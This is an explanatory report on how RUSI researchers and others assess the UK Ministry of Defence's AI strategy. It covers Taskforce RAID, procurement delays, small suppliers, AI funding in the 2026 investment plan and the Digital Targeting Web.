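# RUSI on the UK Defence AI Strategy and the Ministry of Defence's adoption of AI

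## What the Ministry of Defence promised, and who at RUSI examines it

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) is the UK government department that runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. In 2022 it published a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), covering uses from office paperwork to weapons, and since 2025 ministers have added targets, a taskforce and money. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, were writing about the subject before the strategy existed. Much of their work concerns the gap between announcing AI and using it.

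RUSI says on its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*, that it is interested in how states can gain an advantage from AI while managing the risks. Its writers on defence AI come mainly from two research groups. Military Sciences includes Jack Watling, who studies land warfare, Justin Bronk, who studies airpower, and Noah Sylvia, who analyses military command and intelligence systems. The Cyber group includes James Sullivan and Pia Hüsch. RUSI also lists Trevor Taylor, from its group on defence, industries and society, as an AI expert. RUSI's commentaries express their authors' views, and the one discussed next ends with a notice that it does not represent the institute. An argument attributed to RUSI is therefore usually that of one or two people, whose colleagues may disagree.

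### What Babuta asked for before the strategy

Alexander Babuta wrote RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and the Integrated Review* while the government was preparing that review, its 2021 statement of UK security and defence policy. He mainly advised the government to be selective about AI. He expected AI to transform defence in the long run, but considered specific forecasts beyond ten years speculative and thought the early gains would be small improvements to existing processes. He warned that buyers often misread a supplier's figure for predictive accuracy, and that a good figure does not prove a tool is useful in the field. He wanted the government to avoid long contracts until it had assessed a product's real benefits, to keep testing afterwards, and to accept that software without AI would sometimes do the job better.

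Babuta wanted defence to automate repetitive office and data-management work first, because this would free staff time and typically raise fewer ethical problems than more experimental uses. He also wanted it to reuse tools that other industries already relied on, such as language processing and audio and video analysis, and to fund research into ideas that nobody had yet tried on operations. He called for a core group of data scientists inside government who could build many applications without a contractor. He argued that the savings would more than repay the cost of hiring and training them, but he gave no figures.

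### The 2022 strategy

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022, under Boris Johnson's government and less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its aim is for the MoD to be, in terms of AI, the world's "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. The MoD uses "effective" to cover battle-winning equipment and the ability to work with allies, "efficient" to cover productivity, "trusted" to mean safe, reliable and lawful systems, and "influential" to mean having a say in how AI develops worldwide. These explanations contain no numbers and no list of countries to compare against, which makes the aim hard to test.

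Four objectives sit under it. The MoD would:

- become an "AI ready" organisation;
- adopt AI "at pace and scale";
- strengthen the British companies and universities that supply defence AI;
- shape global AI development to promote security, stability and democratic values.

The other phrases depend on "AI ready", which describes an organisation with the culture, skills, data and computing that AI needs, whichever systems it later buys. In 2022 the MoD admitted that it was far from ready. It said its internal processes had often failed to keep pace with the private sector and its data was "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". To address this, it promised a skills framework, a head of the AI profession, new career paths and a Digital Backbone of shared networks, storage and data standards. Some commitments were much firmer than others. The MoD said it would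 "mandate" a basic understanding of AI among all senior leaders, but would only "explore options" for a distinct trade of AI operators and "examine options" for a dedicated AI academy.

The ministry divided its adoption of AI into "AI Now", meaning mature techniques ready for general use, and "AI Next", meaning research. It counted more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes already under way. In May 2021, members of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine-learning planning tool during Exercise Spring Storm. The ministry said the tool saved significant time and produced results at least as good as the human team's, but the strategy includes no measurements from the trial.

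The MoD promised industry a clearer demand signal, meaning clearer information about what it would want to buy, when, and with what budget. Under the international objective, it promised, among other things, to maintain human political control of the UK's nuclear weapons however it used AI in strategic systems. The ethical principles are in a companion policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

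The strategy says, "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." The MoD's head office sets policy, defines capability targets and directs strategic programmes. The ministry's business units and the leads for functions such as digital pursue the forms of AI that suit their work. The strategy gave Strategic Command, which ran capabilities shared by the three services, the job of making the results fit together on operations. Two bodies are jointly responsible for overall coherence. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a head-office team created in 2018, writes the policy frameworks for developing and using AI. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), new in 2022, leads on research, development and technical questions.

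The split makes sense because the uses of AI are spread across the whole ministry, and a single owner could become a bottleneck. But the strategy's summary of the two bodies' roles mentions no power over anyone else's budget, so they would depend on persuasion and head office's backing to keep the work coherent. The DAU seems to have lasted, since an MP's written question from January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Defence: Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still referred to it as a unit of the ministry.

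### How RUSI authors and the ministry judged progress

A search found no full-length RUSI review of the 2022 strategy. RUSI authors have judged it in passing or by its results. The closest to an immediate response was *Trust in AI: Rethinking Future Command*, which RUSI and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, published a week after the strategy. It called for a debate about the cultural and organisational changes that would make UK defence genuinely "AI ready". It dealt with AI that supports military decisions and its effect on the role of commanders, which is only one part of what the strategy covers.

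Hüsch and Sylvia were blunter in a later blog post. According to UKAuthority's *RUSI raises concerns over AI plans at MoD*, they judged that the ministry had a strategy but was not yet well placed to deploy AI successfully. They wanted clearer plans and changes to procurement.

Officials have given a more favourable account. Paul Lincoln, speaking for the MoD, told MPs in committee evidence published by the UK Parliament that the ministry had made "substantial progress" on the actions listed under the four objectives. Both judgements could be right, because many of those actions are frameworks, appointments and training. A ministry can complete them and still have little fielded capability, meaning equipment or software that units can use on operations, with the training and support it needs.

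### From the Strategic Defence Review to Taskforce RAID

Keir Starmer's Labour government published its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025. The review called for an immediate shift towards greater use of autonomy, and the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems to support that shift. The review's other recommendations relevant to AI included creating a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and automating at least 20% of human resources, finance and commercial functions by July 2028. The automation target is close to what Babuta had wanted done first.

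Recommendation 29 was for a protected Defence AI Investment Fund. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that work on the fund's components was making good progress and that the ministry would announce the fund's scope with its investment plan (Parallel Parliament, *Defence: Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan did not appear until the end of June 2026, more than a year after the review.

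Three weeks before that, on 10 June, the MoD's leaders wrote to everyone in defence. The letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), bears the names of the Defence Secretary, John Healey, the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, and three other senior officials. They introduced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, with four areas of work: combining intelligence from many sources, understanding the electromagnetic environment where an enemy is disrupting it, automating parts of military planning, and swarms of uncrewed systems. They also promised a new document, the Defence Strategic Approach to AI, to which each area of defence would respond with its own implementation plan.

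Some of the actions attached to the letter would have been out of place in 2022. The MoD now aims to provide frontier models, the most capable AI systems available, at every level of security classification, and it wants Washington's help in getting access to American ones. Other actions repeat earlier promises to update a skills framework, train people, change the culture and connect the ministry's data. The repetition suggests that the MoD had still not finished becoming "AI ready" four years later, though it does not prove that the earlier promises failed, since the technology has changed and training dates quickly. The only deadline among the actions is a soft one, to encourage all personnel to use AI and take up existing training within a year.

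All four of the taskforce's areas concern military operations, whereas Babuta argued for beginning with office work. Part of his argument is now out of date. He wrote that AI suited narrow, repetitive tasks and became less useful as problems grew more abstract, but the signatories of the letter were describing models that surpass PhD-level intelligence. His advice on contracts and testing still applies. If anything, rapid improvement makes a long commitment to one product harder to justify.

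### The money

On 30 June 2026 the Ministry of Defence published *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which covers the four financial years to 2029/30. The plan gives Taskforce RAID a ringfenced budget of £100 million over that period. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and is to work in sprints of six to nine months. Another £100 million goes to Project FRONTIER, the MoD's programme for decision-support applications, and to related groundwork. The plan also lists £80 million for software to help Army commanders make decisions and £20 million for handling data from underwater surveillance. These four items add up to £300 million, out of a total defence budget of £298 billion.

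A much larger figure appears in the plan's breakdown of spending on novel technology:

| Financial year | AI and autonomy | Uncrewed systems | All novel technology | Novel technology as share of equipment procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £380m | £330m | £2.1bn | 12% |
| 2027/28 | £700m | £340m | £2.6bn | 12% |
| 2028/29 | £1.2bn | £220m | £3.1bn | 15% |
| 2029/30 | £1.3bn | £160m | £3.2bn | 16% |

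The AI and autonomy line in the plan more than triples and totals about £3.6 billion, but an outsider cannot work out from the plan how much the MoD will spend on AI. The MoD does not separate AI from autonomy in the table, or explain how the line overlaps with the £300 million of named projects or the "over £5bn" it advertises for autonomous systems. It also expects AI to be part of larger programmes, such as the Digital Targeting Web and new combat aircraft, and says it will spend much more on AI than the specific AI programmes account for.

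The promised investment fund is also hard to define. The plan's summary applies the label "AI investment fund" to Taskforce RAID, which has half of a £200 million package shared with FRONTIER. In July, an MP asked how much capital the fund had invested. The ministry's reply of 19 August referred to the £200 million as the fund "and associated initiatives" and identified £7.2 million of it as existing (UK Parliament, 2026).

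These sums are not binding commitments. The MoD calls them indicative and warns that it may defer, re-scope or cancel programmes. It must report to Parliament each year on progress and changes, with the first report due by July 2027, so the growth planned for the later years can be checked.

### What the change of government altered

Healey resigned on 11 June 2026, the day after the letter, in a dispute over defence spending, The Brussels Times reported in *United Kingdom: Dan Jarvis named new Defence Secretary*. Jarvis succeeded him and was in post when the MoD published the investment plan. In July, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and gave Jarvis's job to Wes Streeting, the third Defence Secretary in a matter of months, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Wes Streeting appointed Defence Secretary*. Healey returned to government as Chancellor, in charge of the Treasury.

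The programmes have changed less than the people. In the Cabinet Office's press release of 2 December, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), ministers repeated the £298 billion figure and said Taskforce RAID was leading efforts to bring AI into use. They also announced a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, a British company whose Cobalt software the Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. Arondite is to let the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the underlying systems. The money comes from a £180 million government scheme for buying research from British AI firms. Burnham's government has also set up an AI taskforce for the prime minister under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced it on 24 July as a way to put AI at the centre of government.

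The Ministry of Defence's 2022 *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* seems to remain in force by default. In June 2026 its web page labelled it as a Johnson government paper but carried no notice of withdrawal. The MoD does not appear to have published the new Defence Strategic Approach to AI by early December, and no statement has turned up from Burnham's ministers confirming or dropping the old strategy. The implementation plans that each area of defence was supposed to write in response to the new document are presumably on hold until it appears.

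## Buying AI: unclear demand, small suppliers and missing skills

Three years before the 2022 strategy, Taylor argued in the RUSI Journal article *Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2019) that procurement programmes would have to adapt to acquire AI-enabled systems successfully. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes AI as a challenge to traditional defence procurement in general and finds that states are changing how they buy as a result.

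RUSI's 2024 commentary *The UK as an AI Superpower*, by Pia Hüsch and Noah Sylvia, covers the whole public sector and uses the MoD as its example of slow buying. The ministry is a very large customer. It spent £25 billion with UK industry in 2022/23, although that figure covers all goods and services and does not show how much went on AI. Hüsch and Sylvia wrote that companies had long complained about the ministry as a customer, and that their complaints extended to AI.

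### Stating the need

Hüsch and Sylvia wrote that companies large and small had not received clear demand signals about the MoD's operational objectives. Without them, a firm has to guess which product to build and whether anyone will pay for it. Hüsch and Sylvia acknowledged that the DAIC hoped to clarify the ministry's priorities. They also wanted concrete goals for government as a whole for the next three, five, ten and twenty years.

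Jouan, Palicka and Black, of the policy research institute RAND Europe, gave MPs a more mixed view in *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*. They pointed out that the MoD's equipment plan for 2022 to 2032 did not mention AI by name, although it included autonomous platforms, training tools and logistics systems that use it. They saw some advantage in the lack of a formal AI "wish-list", which suggested to them that the ministry was coming to see AI as part of everything it does, including maintenance, rather than as a separate category of equipment.

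They also accepted that suppliers invest better when they know which uses have priority, and found the ministry's AI priorities open-ended and hard to assess, so their disagreement with Hüsch and Sylvia is small. Putting AI inside larger programmes also mostly helps the companies that already run them, because a start-up with a good image-recognition model still has to find out which programme needs one.

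Jouan and colleagues also criticised how the MoD sets requirements and who sets them. It often fixes technical requirements before procurement starts, which works badly for experimental products, and then adds to them or changes them. Senior officials in the front-line commands decide what a programme must do, but most of the MoD's technical knowledge of AI is in the DAIC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. RUSI's *Procurement Reform Starts with Requirement Formulation and the Supply Chain* gives a small example of a better approach, from outside AI. People who had experienced a problem at first hand developed a mobile operating theatre for ships, which is projected to save the Royal Navy £8 million a year compared with refitting a standard medical centre. The commentary's lesson is that one person with real authority, backed by a team from several specialisms, can write a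 good requirement.

The MoD has since conceded much of this. Its *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025) admitted that industry lacked a clear, long-term demand signal and that the ministry had been too specific about requirements. It promised a five-year forecast of planned purchases, earlier conversations with suppliers and an investment plan by autumn 2025, but the ministry missed that deadline. *The UK Defence Investment Plan* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, calls the "Defence Unicorn" search a clear demand signal for investors. The search offers up to £100 million of accelerated contracts to British technology firms that have not previously had MoD contracts. This shows investors that the ministry wants to buy, but firms also need to know which products it wants so they can decide what to build.

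### Finding a supplier

In 2024 many parts of defence, from the front-line commands to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, were buying AI separately. Hüsch and Sylvia thought this reduced the efficiency that AI was supposed to bring. It also makes it harder for a new supplier to work out which office has both a problem it can solve and the money to pay for it.

The government responded directly to the complaint about scattered buying by centralising procurement. The new National Armaments Director took charge of a single £20 billion portfolio made from eight separate procurement budgets, according to Army Technology's *Creation of FTSE 100 company within UK MoD central to defence reform*. The director's group, set up in April 2025, also brought together the ministry's equipment, digital, research and commercial organisations, the UK Defence Journal reported. Firms can still approach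 defence in several ways. For example, they can submit ideas through Taskforce RAID's "industry front door", but this is not a procurement process and does not commit the ministry to anything, according to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page.

Hüsch and Sylvia's larger complaint was that many of the MoD's processes are designed around the primes, the largest defence contractors, while most AI innovation happens in start-ups and other small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The primes have decades of experience with the ministry's security and classification rules, which newcomers have to learn while paying their staff.

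The available figures are consistent with this, although none of them isolates AI. The *Defence Procurement Tracker* from Tussell, which sells procurement data, puts SMEs' share of MoD spending in 2024 at about 5%. The Single Source Regulations Office, which oversees large contracts awarded without competition, counts 798 of them since April 2015, including qualifying sub-contracts, of which 28 were held by companies identifying themselves as SMEs. SMEs have a larger share lower down the supply chain, with 24% of the sub-contracts worth £1 million or more. This suggests that small firms take part in large defence projects mostly as sub-contractors.

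How much the MoD can change this depends on the type of company. Jouan and colleagues warned that the MoD is, and will remain, a much less influential customer for AI than for submarines, where it is the only British buyer and often has only one supplier. Large AI companies can sell to banks, hospitals and many other customers. Hüsch and Sylvia compared the £900 million that the UK had committed to a supercomputer with the $35 billion that Amazon's cloud business had committed to data centres in Virginia. A clearer demand signal from the MoD would hardly alter the plans of a company that size.

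Unclear demand could matter a great deal to a start-up that makes only military products. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), Grace Cassy, who worked on the 2025 review, says that government is the only buyer of purely military technology and that private investors follow its contracts.

Ministers now have a target to raise spending with SMEs by £2.5 billion by May 2028, and a Defence Office for Small Business Growth to help. The Army also has a £900 million framework, or list of pre-approved suppliers, for AI that supports its decisions. Half of the 26 suppliers are British SMEs, which is a real change in who can compete but does not determine how the money will be divided. The trade body techUK has complained that tenders described as SME-friendly often include requirements that small firms cannot realistically meet, according to The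 Mace's *Why NATO and the UK need to support SME's*.

### Signing a contract

Hüsch and Sylvia wrote that SMEs often lack the £25,000 of monthly revenue they need to stay in business while they wait for a contract, so they either fail or turn to easier customers. Hüsch and Sylvia did not explain how they reached that figure, and a firm's real costs would depend on its size.

For example, a firm that needs £25,000 a month and has no income until it wins a contract would need £1.95 million to survive a 6.5-year wait, but £75,000 to survive a three-month one. It might be able to borrow the smaller sum, but few investors would provide the larger one just to keep the firm running while it waits.

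The two waiting times come from the Strategic Defence Review, and they measure different things. The UK government gave 6.5 years as the average time to award a contract for projects of all kinds worth more than £20 million. A start-up selling a modest software tool would not normally bid for one so large. Three months is a target for buying commercial technology quickly. The illustration shows why delay hurts small firms, but it does not show that the MoD has cut the wait for AI from 6.5 years to three months.

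One of two recent attempts to speed up procurement was the Integrated Procurement Model, which the Conservative government launched in February 2024. Hüsch and Sylvia described it as an effort to shorten innovation cycles by focusing on software and working more closely with suppliers, so that suppliers could keep updating their products. At the launch, the minister, James Cartlidge, told MPs that procurement time had already fallen by a year between December 2020 and December 2022 (Parallel Parliament, *Defence Acquisition Reform Debate*, 2024). That reduction came before the new model, so it is not evidence that the model works.

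Labour then introduced a "segmented approach", which took effect on 1 April 2026 and sorts purchases into three groups with different targets. The earlier averages in the table come from a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament.

| Type of purchase | Earlier average time to contract | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Major platforms, such as tanks and frigates | 6 years | 2 years |
| Modular upgrades, such as sensors and communications | 3 years | 1 year |
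| Rapid commercial purchases, such as uncrewed systems and software | None given | 3-month cycles |

Most standalone AI software should fall into the bottom row, which has no earlier average, so nobody outside the ministry will be able to say how much faster those purchases have become. AI that comes as part of a new aircraft or a sensor upgrade would presumably move at the slower pace of that programme.

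There is little evidence of results so far. In November 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard said that the ministry had set no date for meeting the targets, in another answer published by Parallel Parliament. When an MP asked him in September 2026 what proportion of major platforms were reaching contract within two years, he gave no figure and said the approach was at an early stage, Allison reported. Pollard has also said that more than 300 procurements had used at least one of six new commercial routes since March 2025, but that figure does not measure how much time the reforms save.

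Broader claims of success are no easier to check. Defence Digital's *MOD Digital Commercial end of year message to industry* (2025) claims that officials had taken procurements "from years to months, and months to days", but gives no figures. Jones's *£11.8bn in 10 days* (2026) reports that Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, said in July 2026 that £11.8 billion of contracts had followed the investment plan within ten days. Contracts signed that quickly must have been in preparation for some time, and a total for all of defence does not show whether AI start-ups now wait less time for a contract.

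People in the industry were still unhappy when Taskforce RAID began. Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean, told Coulter (2026), in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, that free trials and experiments were an unsustainable way for small firms to work with the ministry. Andy Bloxham, an investor, called the taskforce a credible attempt to move at the speed of software, but said the underlying system was not designed for that pace. Both men would gain from faster contracts, but their account matches the one Hüsch and Sylvia gave two years earlier. RAID may avoid some of the problem because, according to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*, it is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. However, its budget is a small part of what the MoD plans to spend on AI and autonomy.

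In The Telegraph's *Dithering Labour is crippling Britain’s defence renaissance* (2026), Taylor also argued that SMEs would invest more if they had six-year contracts instead of one year with an optional second, followed by another competition. He said that competitions are slow and costly for innovative companies and may leak their expertise. His proposal is compatible with Babuta's caution about long contracts if the MoD first tests a product under a short contract, then commits to the supplier for longer while keeping the right to replace the product.

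Taylor's doubts about competition are harder to reconcile with government policy. The MoD wants more competition. According to its own statistics, it awarded 49% of new contracts in 2024/25 without any, the highest share since 2015/16. Direct awards would spare a start-up the cost of bidding, but they could equally send more work to the companies that officials already know.

### Keeping the software useful

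In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Di Cooke argues that faster contracts would not solve everything. She welcomes the three-month lane but points out that the MoD still has no separate route for acquiring software or AI, and buys both through a framework designed for physical equipment.

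An AI system can get worse without anyone altering it, a problem engineers call drift. For example, a model that recognises vehicles from the air may become less accurate when an enemy changes its camouflage, because the new images don't resemble those it learned from. Cooke warns that a system that passed its tests could fail six months into operational use. The ministry's internal AI rules already require monitoring, and the Integrated Procurement Model allows for repeated upgrades, but she finds that neither has yet led to specific contract terms. She wants contracts to state in advance what would trigger a decision to retrain a model, who would make that decision and how the MoD would pay for the work. Routine retraining would get quick approval, while a change in the model's design or purpose would need fuller checks.

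Rights to data are another difficulty. The MoD's standard intellectual property conditions cover material such as patents, designs and technical documents, but an AI system also depends on its training data and its weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Without rights to these, the ministry may be unable to repair the system or move it to another company. Cooke proposes new standard clauses under which a neutral third party would hold copies of important material in case a supplier fails or refuses to cooperate. She would also make suppliers disclose whose models their products contain and which countries host the computing.

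The MoD shares at least part of this concern. In their June 2026 letter, its leaders said they would "look to create" a fast procurement model that avoids dependence on one vendor. The Arondite contract for interchangeable models addresses the technical side of the problem, but it would not by itself give the MoD any rights over the model it was replacing.

Cooke's clauses could make contracts harder for the small firms the MoD wants to attract. The Strategic Defence Review recommended cutting the burden of defence standards and conditions by at least half, and an MoD team called Commercial X has written simplified terms in plain English for SMEs. Ownership of intellectual property is also sensitive. Companies in the research scheme that funds Arondite keep theirs, according to the Cabinet Office, and it may be most of what a start-up is worth. To reduce these risks, Cooke would limit the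 disclosure and continuity requirements to contracts above a certain threshold, which she does not specify, and would vary the MoD's rights according to what each mission needs. This seems a sensible compromise, but it depends on having officials who can tell which rights matter.

### Finding people who can buy AI

Hüsch and Sylvia doubted that government had enough of those officials. They cited a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023 in which 70% of government bodies said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. The survey covered government as a whole, so it does not measure the shortage inside the MoD. They also reported that contractors, agency workers and temporary staff made up a third of the government's digital and data professionals.

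Hüsch and Sylvia were as worried about leadership as about staff numbers, because senior posts often go to career civil servants and generalists, who can lack the technical understanding to plan for AI. They wanted government to hire private-sector specialists into senior posts for shorter periods and to promote the technologists it already had. They suggested copying the National Cyber Security Centre's Industry 100 scheme, under which private-sector experts work in public institutions for one day a week or one day a month.

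They thought flexible careers could bring private-sector knowledge into government at no extra cost to the taxpayer. That looks optimistic, given that they also blamed uncompetitive salaries for the shortage. Army Technology reported that John Healey, when he was Defence Secretary, admitted the MoD could not match private-sector pay even for the National Armaments Director. Part-time secondments avoid some of the cost but need firm rules on conflicts of interest, since a specialist could help write a requirement that their own employer then bids to meet.

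More expertise will achieve little if the experts have no say in decisions. Forces News reported that Healey complained of 11 "checkers" for every decision-maker in procurement. Adding AI specialists only as checkers could make purchases better informed but slower.

The MoD has begun to train its buyers. Commercial X has started a programme for commercial officers who buy experimental technology, and the first recruits joined in March 2025. It has also produced a "How to buy AI" course with the DAIC. Cooke considers this important early work, but too small for the amount of AI the ministry intends to buy. She wants basic AI training for all procurement officers, because suppliers increasingly put AI into products sold for other purposes, and specialist training for those who manage riskier purchases. The DAIC is also developing a skills framework around five types of AI role, and she recommends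 adding one for procurement officers. Their careers would be overseen by the head of the AI profession, a post that the ministry promised in 2022 and that was still only planned in Cooke's 2026 account.

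## From plans to working systems: data, old software and the Digital Targeting Web

The armed forces can use an AI product only if it can reach the MoD's data, run on its networks and pass its results to people who can act on them. A skilled official can negotiate a good contract for a good product that does not meet these requirements.

### Connecting AI to the ministry's data

In their 2024 commentary, Hüsch and Sylvia wrote that nobody was certain how to integrate AI with the MoD's existing systems, which use a "myriad" of technical standards and interfaces. Programs pass information to each other through interfaces. If two programs have incompatible interfaces, an engineer has to build a translator between them, or someone has to copy the information by hand. Hüsch and Sylvia argued that this limits the data AI can reach and makes it harder to use AI in decisions, analysis and training.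 They expected the Integration Design Authority to help, but AI was only part of its job, which was to integrate the whole of defence.

Suppose the MoD buys a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone footage. The model needs footage in a format it can read, permission to access it, a computer on the right network and a way to alert a commander. It could pass all its tests at the supplier's office and still fail in use because one of these is missing.

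The MoD describes similar problems in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, a March 2026 guide for companies. The ministry's data is scattered across separate systems with different security rules. Units near the front may have little access to cloud computing, and common internet-based tools are unlikely to be available on highly classified networks, so a product that a bank could use immediately may be no use to an intelligence officer. The systems also need shared definitions. If one records a "T-72" and another an "enemy tank" in the same place, software has to determine whether there are one or two vehicles.

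Some of the forces' essential programs were also decades old, did not connect to each other and were difficult to update, Noah Sylvia told The i Paper in April 2026. RUSI's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the MoD was "struggling to modernise" them before it could "add the AI on top". In these brief remarks, he did not identify the programs or say how many there were. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found outdated systems across the public sector.

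Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Andy Burnham signed an agreement in August 2026 making the UK the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The agreement will let British developers train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This could make models better at recognising Russian equipment, but it will not connect British radars to British headquarters.

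### What the Digital Targeting Web is

The MoD's most ambitious attempt to make those connections is the Digital Targeting Web (DTW). The ministry announced it in May 2025, with more than £1 billion in funding, in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. The DTW is meant to link sensors, such as radars and drones, to the people who choose a response ("deciders") and the means of carrying it out ("effectors"), such as missiles, jamming devices or cyber attacks.

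POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a hypothetical example. A Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. The ship's data goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where staff confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their air defences. AI could help by combining reports from several sensors, picking out likely targets and suggesting which available weapon suits each one.

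The most detailed early assessment is RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, an October 2025 commentary by Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson, a former visiting fellow at the institute. They describe the DTW as a broad idea for joining up targeting systems across the forces, rather than a single system or a programme in the usual sense. Most of the technology it needs already exists in separate parts of the MoD, they explain. Officials seemed to be focusing first on deliberate targeting (attacks planned in advance) and hoped that improving it would force the services to share data more widely.

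In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a longer RUSI paper of November 2026, Sylvia considers this second aim arguably as important as better targeting. There is a good case for the approach, because engineers working on a specific military task can see which connections to make first. But they have less reason to repair data that targeting does not need, such as personnel records, even though the MoD also wants to automate office work.

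Other countries have not solved the problem either. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (RUSI, August 2026), Robert Tollast, Sylvia and Matthew Savill write that seamless links between any sensor, decider and effector are more a vision than an operational reality, despite significant progress in Ukraine and the Iran war. They argue that organisation and procedure get far less attention than technology.

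### Who can make the services cooperate

Responsibility for the DTW is divided in three:

- Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC), the former Strategic Command, answers for the outcomes and leads the work.
- The National Armaments Director Group handles technical delivery, with a large role for its digital organisation, Defence Digital.
- The Army, Royal Navy and RAF each improve their own targeting systems.

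Sylvia and Thomson wrote that CSOC could coordinate this work but had limited authority to compel anyone. Each service remained accountable for its own systems, and they doubted that the DTW's leaders had enough seniority or control over budgets to make everyone comply. If the Army chose a data format that did not suit the Navy's ships, for instance, CSOC could argue for a common one but might be unable to impose it. Sylvia and Thomson also feared that CSOC and the armaments group would pursue different agendas.

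Their precedent was the Digital Backbone, which the MoD had set out in its 2021 digital strategy. It had suffered because Defence Digital lacked the organisational and financial power to make it work. As a remedy, they suggested that the Military Strategic Headquarters issue orders on behalf of the Chief of the Defence Staff.

Officials admitted to Sylvia and Thomson that the arrangement was imperfect and said they were willing to change it, but they considered a decentralised start essential to having something ready in 2027. That is a reasonable defence, since the services already own most of the equipment and a full central design could take years. However, Sylvia and Thomson pointed out that each service could become attached to its own way of working, which would cause problems later.

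The MoD has since added a coordinating body, but it is not clear that this has solved the problem of authority. In January 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told an MP that a new Defence Targeting Enterprise Office would "enable the orchestration" of work across defence (Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*). In March the MoD told companies that it wanted "lightweight central orchestration", with each part of the forces owning its products. In November, the first recommendation in Sylvia's paper was still to give the DTW's leadership more authority and resources.

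Common technical standards could partly replace a strong central authority. The DTW team has a design authority and a reference architecture (a common plan for how systems should fit together), but Sylvia and Thomson found that it was deliberately avoiding reliance on a central design. It wanted industry experts to lead in setting standards and planned a single centre where companies could test their products against them. This should make it easier to sell software that works across defence, although companies might try to write standards that favour their own products. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it was aligning the DTW, the Army's Project Asgard and the RAF's Nexus, among others, to common standards. In November, Sylvia was still asking it to publish the architecture and standards.

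### Money, cloud storage and networks

Sylvia and Thomson reported that the DTW's teams would have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year the web itself was due. Until then, companies would have to use existing MoD contracts or contribute their time in the hope of being paid later. Large contractors can afford that more easily than small firms. Sylvia and Thomson blamed much of this on longstanding procurement problems rather than on the people running the DTW. POST later noted that funding depended on the delayed Defence Investment Plan.

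An answer to an MP in December 2025 was consistent with their account. Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*, said that the MoD had signed no contracts for DTW capabilities or equipment since mid-June and had bought only short-term help with preparation and planning.

In its June 2026 investment plan, the Ministry of Defence allocated £1.8 billion to the DTW over four years. Rozouvan (2026) called this additional money in *UK DIP 2026*, a news report for the defence publisher Janes. The trade body techUK counts only £740 million as new funding, on top of the £1 billion agreed after the defence review. Those two sums add up to nearly £1.8 billion, so techUK's reading seems more likely. If it is right, more than half of the money dates from 2025. The plan's table for the DTW shows only the four-year total, so it is unclear whether the teams could start spending before 2027.

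The plan also provides £5.5 billion for the Digital Backbone. In July, the Ministry of Defence told an MP that £420 million of this would pay for four urgent measures to make the Backbone more resilient, covering cyber defence, encryption and the gateways between networks. The plan's wording sounds as if the £420 million is for replacing fragmented networks, but replacing old services presumably depends mostly on the rest of the £5.5 billion.

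The DTW needs a cloud service that can store and search information classified as secret. In October 2025, Sylvia and Thomson wrote that the secret-level cloud should reach full capability soon but appeared to have missed two deadlines already. Pollard told an MP in January 2026 that Google had a contract to provide secret-level hosting for at least five years (Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*). A hosting contract does not mean that every unit can use the service. By June, the MoD was promising a minimum version of its Defence-wide Secret Cloud "later in 2026". It calls this cloud the foundation of the DTW, whose first version was also due in 2026, so any delay would leave little time to build the DTW on it.

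Sylvia and Thomson were more worried about the networks. The Next Generation Communication Network, part of the Backbone, had faced delays and complaints that it was poorly defined, fragmented and not focused enough on combat. Sylvia and Thomson attributed many of these problems to the MoD's limited understanding of what its own digital estate contains. The MoD cannot plan a sensible order for replacing systems without knowing which ones it has and what depends on them.

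POST also reported that the Backbone was behind schedule and repeated the criticism that the MoD's digital estate was opaque. POST consulted Sylvia and Tollast for its briefing, so its account is weaker confirmation than an independent one would be. techUK, whose members sell to the MoD, separately described five years of setbacks and blamed them partly on confusion about the Backbone's purpose and who had authority over its design.

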